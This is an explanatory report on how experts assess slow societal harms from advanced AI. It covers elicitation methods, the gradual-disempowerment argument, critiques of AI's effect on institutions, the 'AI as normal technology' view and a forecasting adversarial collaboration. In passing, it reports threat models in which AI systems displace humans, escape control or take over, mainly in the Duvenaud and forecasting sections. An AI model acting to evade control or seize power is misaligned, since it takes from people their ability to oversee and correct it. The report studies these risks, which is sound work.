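# How experts assess slow societal harms from advanced AI

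## What slow societal harms are and how expert judgement is collected

Advanced AI could cause slow societal harms, which build up over years with no single event to mark them. For example, people may trust each other less, courts may weaken, and fewer passers-by may stop to help. Nobody can count such harms the way they count deaths or lost money, so judgements of how likely and how bad they are rest largely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' beliefs into numbers or rankings. *Unmitigated?* (2026), for instance, used expert severity judgements as one of its yardsticks when checking which AI risks the world's largest companies acknowledge.

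### A blackout and a decline

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another. They opened circuit breakers by remote control and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that draws on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives a slightly higher count of more than 230,000 residents and reports that the outage lasted up to six hours in some areas. Some details remained uncertain, including whether malware found on the companies' networks played any part, but the event has a date, a rough count of people affected and a cause. Newer cases are similar. Zorz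 (2026), in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, reported that a British plant stayed down for four days.

A fall in people's readiness to help strangers, spread over twenty years, would be a slow societal harm. The sociologist Keith Hampton measured a similar decline over ten years for *Why is Helping Behavior Declining in the United States*. He "lost" 7,466 letters in 63 urban areas of the United States and Canada, some in 2001 and the rest in 2011, and used the share that came back as his measure of helping. Helping fell by 10 percent in the United States and did not fall in Canada. Two rounds of letters a decade apart cannot show whether the decline happened all at once or a little each year.

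Whether kindness appears to be declining also depends on the measure. VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, which summarises research on more than 63,000 American participants, reports that cooperation rose slightly between 1956 and 2017. The World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing* reports that helping strangers was 18% above its 2017–19 level worldwide in 2024, even though kind acts in general had fallen from a surge during the COVID-19 pandemic. These findings cover different years, places and acts, so they need not contradict each other, but someone could select data to support either the claim that kindness is declining or the claim that it is thriving.

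The cause is even harder to identify. Hampton had expected Americans to become more helpful after the attacks of September 2001. He ruled out one popular explanation, a retreat into private life, and found the steepest decline in places where the share of non-citizens had grown. In Canada, places with the same change became more helpful, which led him to point to the two countries' different attitudes and policies towards immigrants. His explanation is reasonable, but the letters alone cannot establish it.

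The decline that Hampton measured came before modern chatbots existed. Attributing a fall in helping between 2026 and 2046 to AI will require knowing what would have happened without it, which is hard to predict because the earlier trend was down on one measure and up on others. The baseline for a power grid is simple because the power is normally on.

### Prosocial behaviour and institutional failure

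Prosocial behaviour means acts that benefit others or the group, such as helping, sharing, cooperating, apologising and keeping to fair rules. Researchers can observe much of it directly. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Robert Levine and his students ran five small tests in 36 American cities, which he describes in *The Kindness of Strangers*. They watched whether pedestrians would pick up a dropped pen, help a man with an injured leg retrieve a magazine, help a blind person across a busy intersection, make change for a quarter, or post a lost letter. Other indicators are the share of lost wallets returned and the share of people who tell pollsters they donate, volunteer or help strangers.

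How people behave can differ from how others expect them to behave. The World Happiness Report points out that lost wallets are returned far more often than people think they will be. So an expert who forecasts "trust" and an expert who forecasts "helping" may be forecasting different things, and their forecasts could differ and both be right.

Institutional failure occurs when a body such as a court, legislature, school system or press can no longer do its job. Its indicators are mostly indirect. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring a state's capacity by tax revenue as a share of the economy, the government's control of its territory and the impartiality of public services. The framework was designed to assess a country's exposure to AI-enabled cyber, chemical and biological attacks, but the same indicators could help track a state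 that is losing capacity. Another indicator, from the wallet research, is whether people expect a police officer who finds their wallet to return it.

All these indicators change by degrees, so someone has to decide what level counts as "failure". Gandhi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied their framework to Australia. Without a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries, they found it hard to judge whether Australia's figures were good enough.

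### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, as most writers then did, leaves a great deal out. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, for example by making a fake video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which technology changes the incentives and conditions under which people act. Harm can then follow even when the systems work as designed and nobody intends harm. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause the war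 and widen it.

A rough test for a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would have been much lower if one person had behaved better. A more careful engineer might have prevented the accident, and stopping the forger would have prevented the fake video, but a structural risk would have stayed about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

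Most slow harms are structural by this test. Suppose people stop asking their neighbours for help because an AI assistant answers sooner. Each person makes a sensible choice and the product works, so fixing a bug or arresting someone would not bring the old habit back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples include job losses, monopolies and the erosion of privacy, all of which can happen without an accident or obvious misuse.

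Slow harms can also come from misuse, such as a propaganda campaign against a country's judges whose damage takes ten years to show. And an apparent accident can have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, under pressure to impress a new chief executive and worried that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' models. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that the structural category has vague boundaries and overlaps with misuse and accidents.

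### The common list of risks

Experts need a shared list of risks to compare them. The usual source is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from published frameworks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The team also coded each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after a system's release. Structural harms fit this causal scheme badly because there may be no single decision to code.

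Several of the 24 categories touch on slow harms. The percentages below come from an earlier count of 65 frameworks. They measure how often writers mention a risk, which does not show how important the risk is.

| Category | What it covers | Frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation undermines shared reality and weakens social cohesion | 16% |
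| Governance failure | Regulation and oversight fail to keep pace with AI | 30% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Dependence on AI, which can weaken social ties | 32% |
| Loss of human agency | People hand key decisions to AI and lose control over their lives | 33% |
| Devaluation of human effort | AI-made work disrupts economies and lowers appreciation of human skill | 35% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (for comparison) | People use AI to build or use weapons, including malware | 57% |

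None of the 24 categories specifically covers a decline in prosocial behaviour or institutional failure. "Governance failure" means that the rules for AI lag behind the technology, which is a narrower problem than an institution such as a court no longer working. Experts who rate this list are often rating a related harm rather than either of these two.

### What the experts answer

Organisers differ on whom to invite. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, recruited researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also want social scientists and historians, because they study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. The questions usually take one of four forms, whoever is on the panel.

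A *probability* is the chance that a stated thing happens by a stated date. It is easy to write a question about a blackout, such as "Will a cyberattack cut power to more than 200,000 customers in one country before 2031?" For a decline in people helping each other, the organisers have to choose an indicator, a size of fall and a deadline. If the question is about AI, they also need a way to decide how much of the fall AI caused. If they leave any of this unspecified, experts interpret the question differently, and two people with the same beliefs can give different probabilities.

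*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, whatever its chances. Experts usually give it as an absolute rating, a judgement of one risk on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. Slow harms are hard to rate this way because "if it occurred" covers a wide range, from a slight dip in helping to its near disappearance. Experts can instead spread 100 points over several levels of severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The points represent probabilities, so an expert who puts 60 on "minor" and 5 on "catastrophic" gives those levels probabilities of 60% and 5%.

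A *ranking* puts risks in order, or in its short form picks out the few that worry an expert most. It is quick, but it doesn't show whether first and second place are nearly tied or far apart. If experts are asked to rank by "concern", it also doesn't show whether they put a risk at the top because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because too few people are working on it.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the expert sees two risks and says which is worse, more likely or more concerning. This requires no scale or unit, but it does require many comparisons. Since 24 risks make 276 possible pairs, each expert may see only some of them. A statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model then turns the answers into one score per risk. The scores are relative, so a list of trivial harms and a list of grave ones could produce the same set of scores.

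### Keeping probability and severity apart

Suppose an expert estimates the probability of two harms over the next ten years and scores their severity from 0 to 100. The first harm, a modest fall in people's willingness to help strangers, gets a probability of 60% and a severity of 10. The second, a country's courts losing the ability to rule against its government, gets a probability of 5% and a severity of 90. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 0.60 × 10 = 6 for the first and 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher. If the expert raises the probability of the second to 10%, its expected harm becomes 9 and it ranks above the first.

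A second expert might give the fall in helping a probability of 12% and a severity of 50. That also multiplies to 6. On a single combined score the two experts agree perfectly, yet they disagree about both of the things that went into it. (The multiplication also assumes that a 90 really is nine times as bad as a 10. Levels numbered 1 to 5 carry no such guarantee.)

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters judge the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks separately. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical risks but more damaging. Separate ratings also help to locate a disagreement, since people who differ over likelihood need to look harder at causes, and those who differ over impact at the chain of effects that would follow. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart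 of expert assessments, likewise plots severity and likelihood on separate axes.

Experts still disagree widely when the questions are carefully designed. Some researchers think slow erosion could end in catastrophe, while others expect societies to adapt. Researchers also disagree about whether to measure such harms on the same scale as deaths and money, which would mean deciding, as Saeri and colleagues put it, how many deaths equal the undermining of democratic institutions. It is also unclear whether experts can foresee slow harms at all, because there are few past cases to learn from and it may take decades to find out whether a forecast was right.

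## The view that slow erosion could end in catastrophe

The most developed case for catastrophe is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. It could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, whereas many stories of AI catastrophe involve a system that turns against its makers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and a leading machine learning conference published a version that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

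### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the premise that economies and governments mostly serve people. They also produce wars and pollution, but people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People control these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function. A firm needs workers, an army needs soldiers, and a government needs people who will pay taxes and mostly obey the law, so none of them can let people's lives get too bad. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," said David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

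80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide to the problem, describes how AI might replace people without anyone deciding to push them aside. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI trading system beats human traders, a politician with AI advisers wins elections, and their rivals copy them. Some years later, a company board overrules its AI and the share price falls. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

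Economists' standard objection to the idea that people will run out of work is that, even if machines are better at everything, people can still do whatever they are least bad at and trade the results. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he argues that hiring and supervising an unreliable worker can cost more than the work is worth, which is why few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

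As institutions need people less, they face less pressure to serve them. AI can also make existing bad incentives worse. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which viewers regret watching and creators know is poor. Giving each creator a loyal AI assistant would not help, because a creator who switched to better content would still lose views.

The cultural part of the argument is the least familiar. In the past, a group whose customs left it unable to feed or defend itself tended to disappear, along with its customs. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point. Culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but that limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. Machines would also produce culture and pass it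 to one another.

Changes in one area then worsen the others. Rich companies can influence laws and the media, and a changed culture affects what people buy and how they vote. In the last step, people lose so much influence that they can't regain it. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks although they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need. Duvenaud imagines a long and comfortable period of relative disempowerment, with people in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes later, when people have to compete with machines for scarce land or energy.

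*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a different argument for a similar conclusion, made by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She expects many moderate harms, including manipulation, surveillance, security threats and economic disruption, to accumulate and weaken a society until it collapses. In her account the systems break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think they may keep running very efficiently while serving someone or something else.

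### A state that stops taxing wages

Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year in tax: $60 billion from wages, $20 billion from sales and $20 billion from profits and other capital. If half its workers strike, the treasury loses wage tax at a rate of $30 billion a year and much of the country stops, so the government has to negotiate.

Twenty-five years later, AI does most of the work. Taxes on wages now raise $10 billion, taxes on sales $15 billion, and taxes on AI companies and other capital $75 billion. The same strike reduces wage tax revenue at a rate of only $5 billion a year, and hardly anything else stops.

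Public spending changes too. At a tax rate of 30%, a degree that raises a graduate's pay by $10,000 a year brings the treasury an extra $3,000 a year. Once the degree no longer raises anyone's pay, that revenue disappears. The education minister can still say that learning is good in itself, but can no longer tell the finance minister that degrees raise tax revenue, which was the most persuasive argument.

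Suppose most people in a country live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. If they can no longer earn more, the way to get more is to campaign for a bigger payment. Duvenaud expects this to make politics much less stable. If 30% or 40% of people have the time to protest every day, the government either gives in to whichever group is winning that week or restricts protest. And once people no longer have to get to work, the government loses a practical reason to let them move about freely.

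A new party then promises to rein in the AI companies. Those companies supply most of the state's revenue, so the party has to explain how it will pay the basic income without them. Voters hear the party's case through AI assistants that the same companies run. If the police and army have automated, few people are left in them who might refuse an order. By this stage the economy, the culture and the state each make the others harder to change, although nobody planned it.

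The closest real-world comparison is the rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it says that most citizens of three rentier states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens are fairly well off on average, but they have no elected national legislature. The comparison therefore more strongly supports the claim that such a state can deny people a say in government than the claim that it will let them go hungry. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has stayed both rich and democratic.

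Wages may also not shrink this much as a source of tax. In the model economy of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income recovers from about 40% to about 60% if automation creates enough new tasks for people. Whether the government can cover its spending depends on what it taxes. Its debt grows out of control if it funds a basic income from a 15% income tax, but not if it taxes enough. Under some assumptions, foreign owners end up with nearly all the country's capital. Such a country might lose its wage taxes without gaining much from AI, leaving it with little of the rent that normally funds a rentier state.

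### Hartzog and Silbey on institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a similar argument about AI systems already in use. They posted the paper on 8 December 2025, and the *UC Law Journal* published it in 2026. They say the damage comes from people using AI as its designers intended, which makes it a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

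They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a field such as law or medicine, which courts and hospitals put into practice. An institution survives by adapting, and it adapts because skilled people inside it argue, answer for their decisions and trust one another. One of their examples is the March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to defeat polio. After the vaccine succeeded, the charity turned to preventing birth defects and infant deaths.

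Hartzog and Silbey think AI damages this ability in three ways, which an imaginary office that hears appeals over welfare benefits can illustrate. One is the loss of expertise. New staff used to learn the job by writing decisions, but now they check AI drafts, and after ten years few can recognise a bad one.

The software also recommends an outcome, which an officer signs. Staff used to meet to argue about hard cases, but the meetings no longer seem necessary. A claimant who asks why she lost can't find anyone who really made the decision. Hartzog and Silbey call this short-circuiting. The institution still produces decisions, but without the reflection and conflict that might have led someone to notice that a rule was unfair.

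Staff who take their questions to AI instead of to each other get quicker answers but know their colleagues less well. Hartzog and Silbey argue that this isolation removes the solidarity and good-faith debate that an institution needs in order to change.

They admit that institutions were "fragile and ineffective for some time" before AI arrived, and that removing AI might not repair them. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, likewise says public trust in institutions has been falling year after year. As with Hampton's lost letters, the earlier decline makes it hard to tell what AI has added.

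Hartzog and Silbey also consider a more hopeful proposal, by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, that an agency use AI only if particular people remain accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the agency's legitimacy does not suffer. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken these safeguards. This will probably happen in many offices. But they also claim that AI will do institutions substantial harm "even in its most optimal deployments". An argument from the general features of AI can't settle that claim, so someone would have to compare well-run agencies that use AI with similar ones that don't, over enough years for skills to fade.

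The severity of the outcome is less clear. One draft warns of "social dissolution", while the version quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) warns of "institutional dissolution". These differ greatly in severity, since a country can lose most of its newspapers and still be a functioning society.

The two arguments also lead to different predictions. If Hartzog and Silbey are right, courts and universities should get visibly worse at their jobs, whereas if Kulveit and colleagues are right, services might improve for years while people's influence over them declined. In the imaginary country above, tax revenue as a share of the economy, one of Gandhi and colleagues' indicators, could stay high throughout that decline.

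### What the probabilities cover

Duvenaud has given the most specific estimate. In the same interview, recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin asked him to divide his probability of a bad outcome between a sudden loss of control and a gradual one. Duvenaud gave only an overall probability of 70% to 80% that, by 2100, "almost everything that I value has been destroyed". This includes extinction, as well as a future in which people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody runs.

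The figure therefore covers more than gradual disempowerment alone. He thinks the most likely path is that people gradually lose some of their influence, and then a coup, a failure to control AI or some other fast takeover finishes the process.

Duvenaud's 75% estimate also depends heavily on his values. Wiblin asked how far it would fall if Duvenaud thought it good for the future to be full of intelligent beings doing things he does not now find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5% or 10%, which covers the chance that a lasting world power gets its values mostly wrong. Most of the original figure therefore comes from his view that it would be a disaster for more competitive beings to replace humanity. Someone who expected the same events but welcomed the successors could answer 7%. If a survey asked only for the probability of "doom", those two answers would look like a huge disagreement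 about what will happen.

Others describe the likelihood in words rather than numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers learn to make AI do what they want, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Hartzog and Silbey write that AI is "likely to destroy" civic institutions, a phrase one reader might take to mean a 60% chance and another a 95% chance. 80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are.

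All of these are individual or editorial judgements, and none comes from a panel. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in history, economics and sociology, and said he hoped his "insultingly naive" analysis would provoke experts in those fields to do better.

### Which steps carry the most weight

Each step would need its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that stopped needing their people's work or taxes went on to treat them worse than similar states did |
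| AI replaces people | Labour's share of income falls and stays down, and new kinds of work don't make up the loss |
| The pressure to serve people weakens | Rights, schools and services decline first where automation has gone furthest |
| Drift in one area worsens the others | As AI companies grow richer, laws and media move in their favour by more than ordinary lobbying would explain |
| Recovery becomes impossible | Attempts at reform fail more often as dependence on AI grows, and past some point they all fail |

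The argument depends most on the claim that people have less leverage when their labour is no longer needed. Someone can accept that AI will do nearly all the work and still expect people to live well, because people will own the machines and keep the vote. The argument fails if ownership and the vote still protect people whose labour isn't needed.

Duvenaud's main evidence is historical cases showing that owning nearly everything at the start does not guarantee control later. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. But by Duvenaud's own account, the aristocrats became only a little poorer. That was not a catastrophe, so their case illustrates relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

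He also argues that liberal democracy spread when it did because industrial states needed educated, free citizens. The timing fits, but it also fits explanations based on rising wealth or literacy. Even if that need helped create democracy, democracy may no longer depend on it. Duvenaud himself calls the loss of property rights "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story" and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth forever. That share could be plenty to live on if the economy were enormous.

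The argument that a long decline would end in catastrophe depends on recovery becoming impossible, which is the claim with the least evidence behind it. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios hardly organise, resist or reverse anything, which would be unusual in history. Other experts go further and expect societies to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues treat whether tipping points exist as an open question, and they think people can still intervene.

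Duvenaud thinks AI might help by giving people better warnings and ways to cooperate. He expects competition between states and companies to have the opposite effect, and says it is "not at all clear" which effect will be stronger. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as he thinks they may have done before the First World War.

Researchers have begun to model this contest, with conflicting results. At a workshop that Duvenaud helped organise in 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare, much as an arms race takes money from the poor. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers both keep spending heavily on welfare. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours he was delighted that someone had finally stated a position clearly enough for someone else to rebut.

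## The view that societies adapt and the danger is overstated

The best-known case for expecting societies to cope is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects people and institutions shape. Those effects can still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it.

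*AI as Normal Technology* still predicts that AI will have the downsides that powerful technologies usually have in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), adds that the effects of chatbots on some users' mental health took most observers by surprise.

### Why the effects should come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so even if an AI rapidly improved itself, innovation, adoption and diffusion would still limit how quickly it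 affected society.

Experts who hold this view use electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Change can be even slower where mistakes could do serious harm. The two researchers listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs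 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones that doctors already suspected.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. AI is changing quickly, so these figures can't show how heavily people rely on it in late 2026. But according to the guide, the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

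In the imaginary benefits appeals office discussed earlier, the agency would have to buy and test the software before it could recommend any decisions, and the legislature might have to permit its use. A claimant who couldn't find out who had decided her case might sue. Judges, auditors and reporters could also point out some bad decisions during the ten years in which staff forget how to recognise them.

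This argument is more convincing for institutions than for everyday kindness. A court needs a budget and a procurement process before it can use AI, but a lonely teenager can start confiding in a chatbot immediately. The guide acknowledges that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, but it still predicts that people's habits will change slowly.

### Resilience as the right policy

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means building a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They first proposed it mainly for catastrophic risks, and the guide extends it to more diffuse risks, which would include slow societal harms. They argue that nobody can predict the social effects of AI well enough to prevent all the harm in advance. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2021 he made "eerily accurate" predictions about AI, but he mostly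 got even the direction of its social effects wrong, as he later conceded.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) develops the case for resilience. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI really is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to the paper, Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. The paper argues that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

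They also argue that societies have absorbed similar shocks before. When self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars of damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at fixing weaknesses. Some harm occurred during the adjustment, when 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites.

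Slow harms are harder to adapt to than a computer worm. A worm that crashes computers is hard to miss, and engineers can test whether a fix works. Declining trust between people can't be addressed by paying a bounty to whoever finds the flaw. The 2026 essay is about misuse, and it acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Resilience to slow harms would depend on institutions that notice gradual damage and act on it.

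Narayanan and Kapoor are gloomy about the US government's ability to act, which they say has been weakened by decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the problems caused by not modernising are now obvious. This is a serious problem for the view that societies adapt, because adaptation depends on institutions that may be in decline.

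Narayanan and Kapoor have also declined to put a probability on their view, so they offer no figure to compare with Duvenaud's 70% to 80%. In 2024 they wrote an essay titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Such self-improvement looks less remote in late 2026, when AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, than it did when they wrote.

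### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Slow adoption alone does not refute gradual disempowerment. The imaginary country took 25 years to stop depending on wage taxes. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the same change could still happen over 40 years.

A stronger objection is that firms and governments will continue to need people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that once machines do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. They think more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. If they are right, people will keep the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear will disappear.

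But human overseers could end up like Duvenaud's unreliable workers, costing more than they are worth. Suppose a company pays someone $100,000 a year to check an AI's decisions. She is worth her salary if she prevents $300,000 of mistakes, but if the AI improves until she prevents just $20,000, the company will keep her only if the law or its customers insist. Her job then depends on politics, where Kulveit and colleagues expect people's influence to weaken.

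Another objection is that people have plenty of chances to intervene. The guide describes a long chain of causes between a more capable AI and its effects on society, and individuals, firms and governments can change the outcome at many points along it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is true for now, but they worry that each change makes the next intervention harder, as when a government has to regulate the companies that supply most of its revenue.

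Neither side has shown how often societies correct a slow decline in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples mostly involve technologies that left voters, workers and officials with their usual powers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a technology that might take those powers away.

### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

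The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament, where each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also stood out for reasoning carefully and working collaboratively. Nine were superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts on short-range questions had been unusually accurate, and two were experts in relevant fields.

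The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely. The results show how firmly each group held its view, but because of this selection they do not show how common either view is among experts.

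At the start, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% among the concerned and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics, so the two ranges did not overlap.

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited policy responses to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying more attention. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a less severe AI takeover. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

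Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between them. The sceptics thought humanity would die out only if a long chain of things went wrong, while the concerned thought it would survive only if a long chain of things went right. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and expected the world to keep changing slowly.

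In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), David Mathers, a forecaster who did not take part, argued that if a complicated argument fails to move careful people after many hours, it probably isn't strong enough to justify high confidence. Alex Lawsen, who did take part, replied that the organisers had picked the sceptics because they already disagreed. Both points are reasonable, because the sceptics' resistance is some evidence against the argument, but much weaker evidence than the same resistance would be from superforecasters chosen at random.

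### What the sceptics expect over centuries

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them by 3023, against 40% for the concerned group, and the groups differed mainly in when they expected the harm.

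| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Misuse of AI causes very low well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| At least one of the listed harms before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

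(Each figure is a separate median, so the periods need not add up to the total.)

The sceptics were not generally relaxed about AI, and one said that a 1% risk is high. They were also more worried than the concerned group about very low well-being caused by misuse, one of the outcomes in the survey closest to a slow societal harm. Their median estimate of 4% was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers. However, Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast well over centuries.

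### What counted as a catastrophe

The main question defined existential catastrophe very strictly, as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, either the world's annual output stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars or its population stayed below one million for at least a million years.

For a collapse to count, world output would have to fall by about 99% from its 2022 level of roughly $100 trillion and stay that low for more than 900,000 years. That is over three times as long as our species has existed.

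In 2100 the world could have seven billion people and an output of $300 trillion even though every country's courts rule as the government tells them to, elections have stopped, the press can no longer check what officials say, and people rarely help a stranger. A forecaster who was certain of this future could answer 0% to the main question, because output would be 300 times the threshold and population 7,000 times. Even if the ruined institutions destroyed nine-tenths of output, $30 trillion would remain, still 30 times the threshold.

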